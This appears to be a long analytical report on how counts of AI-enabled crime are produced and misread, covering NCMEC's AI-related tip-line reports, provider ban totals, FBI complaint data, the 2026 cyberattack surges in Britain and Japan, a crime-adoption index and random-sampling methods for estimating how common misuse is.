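| Attempt | The offender tried to get an AI system to help, whether or not it did | A fraudster asks a chatbot for a fake bank letter and it refuses |
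| Use | AI output formed part of the offence | The chatbot writes the letter and the fraudster sends it |
| Contribution | AI made the offence possible, cheaper or worse | The fraudster could not have written the letter in the victim's language |

The top three rungs are nested. If AI made an offence worse, the offender used it, and anyone who used it must have tried to. A mention is different because it describes what someone recorded, not what the offender did. A count of mentions can therefore be larger or smaller than the number of uses, and only checking the files can show which. The Dorset keyword search and the losses that British victims linked to AI were both counts of mentions.

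Counts of attempts depend on whether providers look for them. If a model refuses every request for a fake bank letter, its provider may still record thousands of attempts, while a provider that doesn't look for such requests will record none. The first provider will appear to have the bigger problem, even though its model wrote none of the letters.

Some officials have started to ask for counts that distinguish between kinds of AI involvement. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC how many reports contained material that "references a generative AI technology" and, separately, how many had a "generative AI nexus" to particular offences. Separate counts are an improvement on a single total, but "nexus" could still cover an attempt, a use or a looser connection.

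### What AI adds

Estimating how much harm AI adds requires comparing the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without AI. Counting the cases in which offenders used AI is not enough, because offenders use many tools that add no harm. Nearly all fraudsters use email, for example, but many would use the telephone or the post if they had no email.

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each use a chatbot to write to a victim, and each victim loses £1,200. Counting every fraud that used AI gives 1,000 frauds and £1.2 million in losses. Suppose also that without AI, 900 of the fraudsters would have written less convincing letters themselves and taken £1,000 each, £900,000 in total, and the other 100 would have done nothing. AI has therefore added 100 frauds and £300,000 in losses, a tenth of the frauds and a quarter of the losses in the first count.

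Offenders may also switch to AI from other methods. If a gang moves its callers from ordinary scams to cloned voices, AI-enabled frauds might rise by 500 while other frauds fall by 400. A count of AI uses would then show 500 new frauds, although the total had risen by only 100. AI may also save offenders time without doing victims further harm. A gang that can write its letters in half the time might approach twice as many people, or it might approach the same number and finish sooner.

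Nobody can observe how much crime there would have been without AI, so researchers have to estimate it. One approach is to compare an offence that AI can help with to one that it can't. Suppose telephone fraud rises by 30% in the two years after voice cloning becomes cheap, and doorstep fraud rises by 10%. The difference of 20 percentage points is an estimate of what cloning added. It is a good estimate only if the two offences would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and if doorstep fraudsters haven't moved to the telephone. Researchers can also give volunteers a task with and without AI and compare the results, but volunteers may behave differently from criminals who choose their own tools.

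Such comparisons are difficult, and counts from the lower rungs are much easier to produce. A count of uses can still help a provider know how many customers to look for, and it sets an upper limit on the number of offences that AI made possible. But it doesn't measure how many offences would disappear without AI.

### The tip line's AI reports

The CyberTipline's count of AI-related reports shows how combining several rungs can affect a total. NCMEC, which Congress established to take tips about child sexual abuse and pass them to the police, started the count in 2023 and recorded 4,700 reports that year and 67,000 in 2024. *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), a July 2025 New York Times story republished in The Star, put the total for the first half of 2025 at 485,000, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. The full-year total was 1.5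 million, about 1.1 million of them from Amazon.

The New York Times described the 485,000 as reports of AI-generated abuse material, which would put them on the "use" rung. Two months later, NCMEC's own announcement, *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025), gave a total of 440,419 reports of generative AI "related to child sexual exploitation" for the same six months, up from 6,835 a year earlier. It did not mention the newspaper's different total or break down its own.

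The report statistics needed to be broken down because the reporting form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn drew on interviews that she and a colleague had conducted with companies and NCMEC for an earlier study. She wrote that companies ticked the box for newly generated images, text prompts asking for such images, attempts to upload existing material, and existing material found in their AI training data.

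Amazon's reports were of the last kind. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026) describes how Bloomberg reporters established in January 2026 that the company had been scanning data from the public web before training its models on it. Amazon's software reduced each file to a short code, called a hash, and compared it with the codes of known abuse images of real victims. Amazon said none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Nothing in the reports showed that an offender had used AI, and their only connection to AI was that Amazon was building a model.

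Amazon also told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing anything, which produced many false positives. In April, Amazon (2026) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that people had reviewed the 1,098,047 matches from 2025. The company concluded that 4,376 were abuse material and the other 99.6% were false positives, and it retracted the reports of those false positives. Amazon did the review itself. NCMEC could not have done it from the original reports because they contained neither the files nor their hashes.

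Amazon says in its annual report on the subject that it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 1,800, a specificity of about 99.95%. False positives still outnumbered real cases by 250 to one.

### How the share depends on the definition

NCMEC first broke down the 1.5 million in *The Work Never Stops* (March 2026). Later that year it removed Amazon's reports from the headline figure, and its main page on the subject, *Generative AI (GAI)*, now gives a total of "more than 400,000" for 2025. Both versions use the same categories, but the shares are very different. The table uses rounded numbers, most of which NCMEC gives as minimums.

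| NCMEC's category | Reports in 2025 | Share of 1.5 million | Share of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | 73% | Removed |
| AI somehow involved, but not clear how | 133,000, later 200,000 | 9% | 50% |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file, no text prompt | 145,000 | 10% | 36% |
| Users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000 | 2% | 8% |
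| Other companies' finds in training data | 12,000 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Users generating or possessing AI material | 7,000 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Other, including chats | 3,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Users who generated or possessed AI material make up about 0.5% of the original total. Adding those who tried to generate it and those who used AI on an existing file brings the number to 182,000, or about 12%. NCMEC's annual report uses this wider group and describes it as offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. The same two groups make up about 2% and 46% of the smaller total.

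The wider group depends mostly on the 145,000 reports without a text prompt, and NCMEC's descriptions of them vary. The March announcement refers to users altering or manipulating files, which would be a use of AI. The current page's wording, "engage or alter", might include someone who uploaded an old image to a chatbot and got nothing back, which would be an attempt at most.

The unclear reports widen the range further. In the first version, the categories other than Amazon's added up to about 330,000, although roughly 400,000 reports remained after subtracting Amazon's. NCMEC then raised the unclear category from 133,000 to 200,000, which closes nearly all of the gap but leaves the AI's role unknown in half of the remaining reports. The share of reports that involved a user generating or possessing AI material is 2% if none of the unclear reports did, and 52% if all of them did. For the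 wider group, the limits are 46% and 96%. An estimator who leaves out the unclear reports in effect assumes that they resemble the others.

The figure for 2024 may need the same correction. Pfefferkorn notes that the Amazon account responsible for these scans filed 30,759 reports that year. If Amazon ticked the box on all of them, they make up almost half of the 67,000 that NCMEC still gives for 2024, and comparing that total with the corrected figure for 2025 understates the growth.

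The checkbox also led to an error in the opposite direction. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted the files had marked only about 11,000 of them, although NCMEC had added an option for this to the form in October 2023. Even if all the companies' labels were correct, they missed at least 93% of the files that the staff identified. Amazon's million reports are not in this comparison, presumably because they came without files.

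The staff's count is the closest thing in these data to a measure of use, because people looked at the files. It is still inexact, since analysts can mistake a realistic AI image for a photograph, or the reverse. Researchers quoted by The New York Times said in 2025 that new AI material was becoming almost indistinguishable from real abuse. The count also differs from the other figures in unit and period. The 158,000 are files over three years, while the 7,000 are reports in one year, and a single report can contain many files. Companies submitted 61.8 million files in 2025, so even if all 158,000 had arrived that year, they would have made up about 0.3% of the total. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025.

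### How the press and Congress read the figure

The New York Times published a correction the day after its story. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the correction explained that the 485,000 reports included attempts to create material as well as finished material. This reclassified some of the reports from use to attempt, but most of them involved neither.

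Senator Cornyn's office announced a bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, saying that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate" and citing nearly half a million incidents in six months. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* repeated the figure as reports of AI-generated material. The bill would have the government's standards institute write a voluntary framework for finding and removing abuse material in training data. Amazon was already screening its data for such material, and its screening had produced most of the reports that the senators cited as evidence of AI-generated images. There was other evidence for the bill, since Stanford researchers had found more than 3,000 likely items of abuse material in one widely used dataset. But if more companies scanned their data with Amazon's threshold and ticked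 the same box, the tip line's AI total would rise again.

The error persisted after Bloomberg's report. In March 2026 Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to NCMEC that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing" and cited the 440,419 reports. He also cited Bloomberg's article in a question about training data, but did not connect it to the number. His questions did lead to better information. NCMEC replied with the breakdown, and his follow-up letter to Amazon produced the count of false positives. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon now has people confirm the matches from public web data before it reports them.

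Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations, but she thought the form had to change. NCMEC had known since at least February 2025 that companies meant different things by the box, and she argued that Congress could not make sound policy or judge NCMEC's needs while that misunderstanding persisted. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year overhaul that would allow more detailed reports. It added that companies decide what to put in them, so a better form would still depend on their answers, and that Amazon had chosen to give almost no detail. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the information needed to act on them (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

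NCMEC has a point about the companies, but it could have avoided this error without a better form. Amazon filed the reports through a separate account, so NCMEC could have published the total with and without them from the start, as it later did in March 2026.

Some of the corrections went too far. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated material, and Techdirt concluded that the real volume was apparently very small. Both relied partly on an NCMEC official's remark to Bloomberg that, Amazon aside, AI-related reports had come in "really, really small volumes". But without Amazon's 380,000 reports, the total of 485,000 for the first half of 2025 is still about 105,000, compared with 6,835 a year earlier. Many of these may have been attempts or uploads, so they do not show how much AI material there was. The IWF's analysts, who look at each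 file, also found a steep rise, from 13 photorealistic AI videos in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 (about 5% of that year's 63,682 criminal videos), according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. AI-generated material was very probably increasing, though the tip line's total could not show by how much.

In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) reported a rise of more than 8,400% in two years, citing Childlight, a child-safety research institute. That compares 4,700 AI-linked reports in 2023 with the corrected total of 400,000 in 2025. The arithmetic is right, and EconoTimes's *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) pointed out that the reports are not unique victims or images and that many do not establish what part AI played. NCMEC gives categories only for 2025, so its figures can't show how much of the rise came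 from people generating abuse material and how much from companies ticking the box more often.

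## Reading counts of banned accounts, complaints and incidents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 22,364 complaints that refer to AI. Like counts of customs seizures, these figures depend on how hard people look. They also depend on who complains and what counts as a case.

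### From a count to an estimate

False positives aside, the number of real cases is the count divided by the detection probability. Suppose a provider bans 3,000 accounts for fraud. If it catches half of all fraudulent accounts, there were 6,000 of them, but if it catches 5%, there were 60,000. Even if the provider knows its own count exactly, the estimate varies tenfold between these two detection rates.

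Trends in ban counts can also mislead, because detection rates change. A provider that bans 1,000 fraudulent accounts at a detection probability of 10% has 10,000 of them. If it bans 3,000 the next year at a detection probability of 30%, it still has 10,000, even though bans have tripled.

Better detection can explain only a limited rise in bans, because a detection probability cannot exceed 100%. A provider that initially detects 10% of misusers could see bans rise tenfold with no change in misuse. One that initially detects 50% could see them double at most, so if its bans triple, either misuse has grown or the provider is banning more innocent people. Even a rough estimate of the initial detection probability can therefore rule out some explanations.

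The calculation leaves out fraudsters who run open-weight models on their own computers. A provider could estimate how likely it is to catch a fraudster by having staff pose as fraudsters and counting how many get banned, but the estimate would apply only to fraudsters who behave as the staff imagine.

### Banned accounts

Anthropic has published ban totals for four consecutive half-years, and its description of what can lead to a ban changed along the way.

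| Period | Accounts banned | Rules that Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage Policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage Policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage Policy, terms of service, region policy |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage Policy, terms of service, region policy |

The first two totals come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which mention only the Usage Policy, the rules on what customers may do with the models. The wider wording appears in the January 2026 edition and may explain some of the doubling in late 2025. It cannot by itself explain the much larger jump that followed, because the wording was the same in both periods, although Anthropic may have enforced the added rules more strictly. The company gives no reason for the jump and does not break down the bans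 by cause.

Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) lists several reasons for banning an account: repeated breaches of the usage policy, opening the account from an unsupported country, breaking the terms of service and being under 18. A 17-year-old doing homework and a ransomware gang would each add at least one to the total, and the gang might add more because it can open a new account after each ban. Anthropic also began asking some users to verify their identity in April 2026, which could have exposed accounts that had broken the region or age rules for months.

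Appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistaken. In the second half of 2024, 36,000 users appealed and Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans, or 4% of the appeals. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 appealed and it overturned 42,000, or 11%. The overturned bans are 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans, but if the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million people lost their accounts by mistake. That estimate is probably too high, because an honest customer has more reason to appeal than a fraudster who can easily open another account, though many honest customers probably switched to a competitor without appealing. The success rate may have risen because Anthropic banned more broadly and caught more innocent users, or because reviewers became more lenient.

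Anthropic breaks down its reports to NCMEC's tip line by detection method, which shows how a count depends on the detection tools. It filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier, a program trained to recognise images that nobody has catalogued yet. Without the classifier, the total would have been 13% lower, even if the same users had uploaded the same files.

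### Threat reports

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly publishes case studies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned after they produced social media posts about data centres and tariffs. It does not give the number of accounts in either cluster. Most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no response.

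A tally of such operations would count very different cases equally. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, includes a network that posed as a dating agency to take money from young men in Indonesia. That network would count as one operation, as would a cluster whose cartoons hardly anyone saw and an extortionist who, according to Anthropic, used its Claude Code programming tool against at least 17 organisations.

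The cases in these reports depend on leads and on what a company chooses to write up. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that ran investment, romance and gambling scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI might have missed the group if WhatsApp's staff had not noticed it. The choice of cases can also reflect a company's interests. Both influence operations in the June report touched on OpenAI's own industry, and the company called one of them significant but found no sign that it had changed public opinion.

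Adding up several providers' reports would not solve the problem, because offenders move between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of their work. One gang could then appear in three companies' reports, while another that uses only open-weight models appears in none. OpenAI reported in February that China's covert online operations favour Chinese open-weight models run locally.

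TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) summarises similar findings from Google's threat researchers. They found malware called PROMPTFLUX that rewrites its own code to avoid detection. TRM Labs, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, notes that investigators have so far seen it only as a prototype. Google's researchers also documented an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, and they believe the attacker used AI to develop the attack. Anyone counting cases from such reports would have to decide whether to include prototypes and attacks that researchers believe involved AI.

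### Incident databases

Public incident databases rely mostly on news stories. People submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors group them by event. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find incidents in the news. Both remove some duplicates, so fifty articles about one voice-cloning case are not necessarily counted as fifty incidents.

However, neither database can include a case that no journalist reported. Journalists look for novelty, so a fake kidnapping call in a relative's cloned voice may make the national news the first time it happens but probably won't make the local paper the five-hundredth time. The number of recorded incidents could level off while the calls multiplied, or jump after a scandal because editors want more stories of the same kind. The databases also cover English-speaking countries and famous victims best, so differences between countries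 would reflect news coverage more than crime.

### The FBI's AI complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. It also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. There were 22,364 of them, 2.2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses.

The chapter on these complaints is titled "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Used in Cybercrime", but the definition in the appendix requires only that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". On the ladder, this is a count of mentions. It would include complaints from a victim who recognised a deepfaked celebrity in an advertisement, one who wrongly suspected a chatbot, and one who asked ChatGPT whether an investment was a scam and mentioned doing so.

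In the scam reports that TRM Labs analyses, mentions of AI have risen about 25-fold since 2022, but reports in which AI was part of the scam have risen only about 13-fold. The rest of the growth came from victims who used tools such as ChatGPT to look into a scam they had already encountered. If AI was part of the scam in every 2022 report that mentioned it, which is plausible because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, about half of the recent mentions concern the victim's use of AI and not the offender's. The FBI's complaints may have a different mix, but its definition does not exclude such mentions.

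The opposite error is a victim who never notices the AI. The FBI's figures for each type of crime fit this explanation.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Refer to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar frauds | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
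| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

The share is highest for investment fraud, where victims can often see the AI, as a fake video of a celebrity or a "trading bot" that the fraudster claims to be selling. It is lowest for phishing and similar crimes, where AI would mostly write text or code that looks like a person's. A bookkeeper who receives a fluent email from a false chief executive cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote it. The table may therefore reflect how visible AI is to victims of each crime more than how often offenders use it.

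People over 60 mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Offenders may use AI less against older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect that AI was used.

Total investment losses exceeded $8 billion, while those with a reported AI connection came to $632 million. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That is probably true, but the gap does not show it, because it would be just as large if victims had recognised every use of AI and the other fraudsters had not used it.

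To estimate the real share of complaints that involve AI, one needs two more numbers:

*real share = share that mention AI × proportion of mentions that are right ÷ chance that a victim of AI notices and mentions it*

If half the mentions of AI are right and one victim in five notices its use, the real share is 5.5%. If nine in ten mentions are right and only one victim in twenty notices, it is 40%. The proportion of victims who complain to the FBI does not affect the result, provided that victims of AI-enabled crime complain as often as other victims. A share is therefore easier to estimate than a total, which cannot be calculated without that proportion.

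The $893 million in losses is the total lost by people whose complaints mentioned AI, not the amount that AI added. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of it. The breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints. The number of complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency is 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another. The FBI warns that its statistics can change as investigations proceed, so the tables may come from different dates.

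There is no trend yet, because the FBI did not record AI as a category in earlier years. The 2026 figure will reflect another year of publicity about deepfakes as well as the crimes themselves.

### The surges of autumn 2026

In a November 2026 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, co-written by one of its incident handlers, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin's account, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), gives no number for the rise.

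Still, the claim about AI rests on fairly direct evidence. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which an AI agent probes a network for weaknesses. The NCSC named six of them and said Artex was getting the most attention. These tools are noisy and easy to detect, and an analyst who finds one in the logs does not have to guess whether AI was involved. The agency therefore has good evidence on the "use" rung of the ladder.

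Because these attacks were easy to notice, their trend is hard to extend forward or backward in time. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. If attackers switch to them, reports of AI-assisted attacks could fall while the attacks continue. The count may also have missed attackers who used AI less noticeably before September, for example to write a phishing email.

Whether AI had increased the total number of attacks is a separate question. On 3 November, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in their exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible, because attackers may have used AI to do what they used to do by hand, or any rise in total attacks may have been too recent to show. The NCSC also said that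 the weaknesses under attack were not new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, so many of these victims might have been vulnerable to attackers without AI too.

Japan, by contrast, has a precise count but little evidence about AI. Its Personal Information Protection Commission received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from about 10 to about 52.

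Better detection alone could explain a fivefold rise only if companies had been finding and reporting fewer than a fifth of their breaches in September. That is possible, because the law requires companies to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so undiscovered breaches go unreported. Publicity may have prompted companies to look for breaches. Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, reported on 12 October, in the middle of the 16 days, that the ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space". A company that checked its logs that week might have found a break-in from the summer, which would count towards October. But publicity cannot fully explain the rise, because the monthly figures had been climbing since July. There were 1,264 reports from April to September, slightly more than in the whole of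 the previous fiscal year.

The unit of counting matters even more, because one attack on a cloud service can expose the data of many client companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press story, reports that a single attack in November on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would add more reports than the Commission received between April and mid-October. The story also cites a private survey that found 237 breaches in Japan in all of November, so the survey evidently did not count every affected company. It found 52 breaches at cloud services that month, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer.

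The Commission's figures show that far more Japanese companies were reporting breaches, and the private survey is evidence that attacks on shared services really increased. Neither source measures how many attacks involved AI, and *Double Trouble* says only that many breaches "are thought" to involve it. The British evidence makes this more likely, because Artex and its rivals are available everywhere, but it doesn't show what percentage of breaches involved AI. Investigators could estimate that percentage by taking a sample of the 830 reports and checking each company's logs for traces of the known tools.

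Other published totals from Japan need different corrections. The count of 260 million people whose data leaked between April and mid-October is about twice the country's population because it includes many people more than once. It also leaves out financial and telecommunications companies, so it understates the leaks.

### A score of 54 out of 100

Some security companies combine many kinds of evidence into an index. TRM Labs puts the adoption of AI in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100 in 2026, up from 28 in 2024. This score does not mean that criminals use AI in 54% of cases.

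TRM Labs scores four types of crime (scams, hacking, ransomware and drug markets) from 0 to 100 on three components. Prevalence is the share of known activity that shows a link to AI. Lifecycle breadth is the number of stages at which someone has used AI, from choosing victims to cashing out. Sophistication is how advanced the AI use is, from simple generated text to autonomous systems. TRM Labs combines the components using weights that its methodology section does not give.

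Only prevalence measures how common AI use is. If the weights were equal, a score of 54 could come from a prevalence of 0 with 81 on both breadth and sophistication, or from a prevalence of 100 with 31 on both. One case can sharply raise breadth and sophistication. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it called the first ransomware attack in which an AI agent did all the technical work. A single attack of that kind is good evidence for raising the sophistication score, but it adds almost nothing to prevalence.

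The scores also tend to be higher for years with more published research, because TRM Labs counts a capability for a given year only if a dated source shows that it existed by then. This rule keeps hindsight out of the older scores. Where TRM Labs cannot measure the use of AI directly, its experts assign a score. Like the OECD's fixed point, this score depends on expert judgement, but the OECD at least publishes the formula that turns its judgement into a total.

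A further problem is the headline that adoption "surges 40% year on year", because points on a scale like this are not quantities. The rise from 28 to 54 in two years is about 39% a year, but a crime type that scores 60 does not have twice as much AI use as one that scores 30.

TRM Labs' individual findings are more useful than the score. The weakest is a roughly 400-fold rise in reported losses from AI scams between the first and second quarters of 2026, which the company says rests on a very small base and "a single outsized report". The company also finds hardly any AI in the drug trade, where buyers distrust markets that look AI-generated. That finding is more credible because TRM Labs sells crime-tracing software and has little to gain from it.

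### What the counts can support

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a practice exists. OpenAI's evidence shows that fraudsters have used a chatbot to keep romance scam victims talking, even if we don't know the probability of detecting such fraud. Case reports also show how a method works and where it fails. JadePuffer's AI agent broke into a network and encrypted the files, but the victim had no reliable way to pay. A bank or a police force can act on details like these without knowing how many similar cases there are.

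A count can also set a lower limit, but only after someone has removed the false positives. If half the complaints to the FBI that mention AI were referring to the victim's own chatbot, the limit would be roughly 11,000 complaints, and lower still if some of the other victims were wrong to think the offender used AI. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans cannot yet serve as a lower limit for misuse of any kind, because they include people banned only for the country they live in.

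Inferring a trend from these counts requires the strongest assumptions, because the counting rule and the detection probability must both stay the same. A provider could help by leaving one detector unchanged for several years and publishing its results separately from those of newer tools. Offenders would gradually learn to avoid the old detector, so a fall in its count could reflect either less misuse or more evasion, but a rise would be hard to attribute to better detection.

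Cryptocurrency thefts come close to meeting the condition because the stolen money moves on a public ledger and the victims usually notice. TRM Labs recorded 83 hacks in the first half of 2025 and 201 in the first half of 2026. Better detection alone could explain that rise only if fewer than about 41% of hacks were detected in 2025, which seems unlikely for thefts of this kind, so the increase is probably real. The ledger doesn't show how much of it is due to AI. Much of the rise came from attacks on flaws in published code, which AI makes easier to find, but TRM Labs infers AI's contribution from what the tools can do and did not count the hacks that used them.

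## Checking random samples of AI use

A random audit picks the cases to inspect by lottery, so its estimate of how common an offense is doesn't depend on how well the usual searches find offenders. If customs officers open 1,000 randomly chosen containers and find fakes in 40, then about 4% of all containers hold fakes, give or take 1.2 percentage points. Smugglers can't lower the chance that their containers are opened, though they may still fool the officer who opens them.

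Tax authorities have long used random checks. The US Internal Revenue Service mostly audits returns that look suspicious, and the results are a poor guide to other returns. To estimate how much tax goes unpaid, it also audits a random sample through its National Research Program, and Britain's tax authority runs a similar programme of random enquiries. These audits still miss some income, such as cash wages that left no paperwork, so the IRS raises its estimates to compensate. US customs has also examined randomly chosen imports to measure how many comply with trade law. The drawback is that inspectors spend most of their time on honest people, as in the container example, where 960 of the 1,000 inspections find nothing.

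### Test purchases

Undercover purchases can look like a random audit even when the items weren't chosen at random. Investigators for GAO's *Agencies Can Improve Efforts to Address Risks Posed by Changing Counterfeits Market* (2018) bought 47 items from independent sellers on five popular shopping websites and asked the brand owners to test them. Twenty (43%) were counterfeit.

| Product | Bought | Counterfeit |
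|---|---|---|
| Nike Air Jordan shoes | 15 | 0 |
| Yeti travel mugs | 9 | 6 |
| Urban Decay cosmetics | 13 | 13 |
| Phone chargers with a safety mark | 10 | 1 |

GAO called its sample "nongeneralizable", so 43% is not an estimate for online shopping, or even for these five websites. The investigators chose types of products that customs often seizes as counterfeits, and they generally bought the cheapest offers. Both choices probably raised the share of fakes. They also avoided sellers with customer ratings below 60%, which may have lowered it. The share also depends on the mix of products they bought. It would have been 32% if they had bought another 15 pairs of genuine shoes, or 56% if they had bought another 15 fake cosmetics.

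All 15 pairs of shoes were genuine. If 27% of the pairs on offer had been fake, the chance of that result would have been below 1%. The result is still compatible with the OECD's fixed point, because GAO bought one brand from sellers who shipped from US addresses, while the 27% is for footwear imported from China. But it shows that the rate for one set of shoes is a poor guide to the rate for another.

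The purchases still provided evidence that seizures could not, because every item came from within the United States and any fake made abroad had therefore already passed the border. Some items came from sellers with ratings of up to 100%. A researcher can run the same kind of test on AI by asking several chatbots for a phishing letter.

To make an estimate from test purchases, GAO would have needed to choose them at random from a list of all the offers for a product. Shopping websites have such lists, and AI providers have the equivalent in their logs.

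### Drawing and labelling a sample of logs

A provider first has to define the violation precisely enough for two reviewers to agree on most cases. "Fraud" is too vague, but "conversations in which the user asks for text meant to trick a real person out of money, whether or not the model complies" makes the conversation the unit and counts attempts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses a similarly precise question about chatbots and self-harm, which specifies the users (people in the United States who seek support), the systems, the outcome (the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it) and the period (a calendar year).

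The provider then draws the sample. Social media companies have the most experience with this, because they have measured harmful posts by sampling for years. Facebook (2019) samples views rather than posts and counts how many of the sampled views showed content that broke its rules. A post's chance of entering the sample therefore grows in proportion to its views. The metric includes posts that nobody reported and posts that reviewers wrongly left up, which a count of removals would miss.

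Facebook also publishes a "proactive rate", the share of removed content that it found before any user reported it. For hate speech, the rate had passed 97% by 2021. But the rate leaves out harmful posts that were never removed, so a company that found 97 of the 100 posts it removed would score 97% whether it had missed ten others or ten million. Facebook (2021) acknowledges this limitation and therefore treats prevalence as its most important metric.

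Violations are usually rare, so a plain random sample consists almost entirely of innocent items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest deals with this. Its safety software gives each item a risk score, and riskier items are more likely to be selected. The analysts then correct for this with weights, so that an item ten times as likely to be selected as an ordinary one counts for a tenth as much. Samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

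The risk score affects how often reviewers look at an item, but not whether it counts as a violation. If the software gets worse at spotting risk, the estimate becomes less precise but not systematically too high or too low. This works only if every item has some chance of selection, so the formula adds a small constant to every score, and new items without a score receive a typical one. Counts of bans and seizures can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how likely each offender was to be caught.

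Facebook's unit does not work well for chatbots. A harmful post does its damage when people see it, but usually only the person who asked for a chatbot's reply reads it. Victims see the fraudulent letter later, elsewhere, and the same letter may go to a million people. An AI provider that counts conversations or accounts can learn how often people seek help committing fraud, but not how many victims that help reached.

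Labelling used to be the expensive step. Pinterest now has a large language model label the items under instructions that specialists have reviewed. The model must pass a test on items that specialists have already labelled before it can produce a metric, and people check a random subset every day. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and that labelling costs fell more than tenfold.

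People are still needed because a model can err in the same direction thousands of times. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for evidence of substance misuse in British police incident logs. The model found it in 12.8% of cases, but the estimate fell to 5.0% after a person reviewed a large sample and the researchers corrected for the errors. The problem could not have been detected from the model's output alone. A weakness of the correction is that it relies on one reviewer's judgement.

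### Correcting for wrong labels

If the provider knows the sensitivity and specificity of its labeller, it can correct the result with a formula. The flagged items consist of real cases that the labeller caught and innocent cases that it got wrong:

*flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving for the true rate gives

*true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

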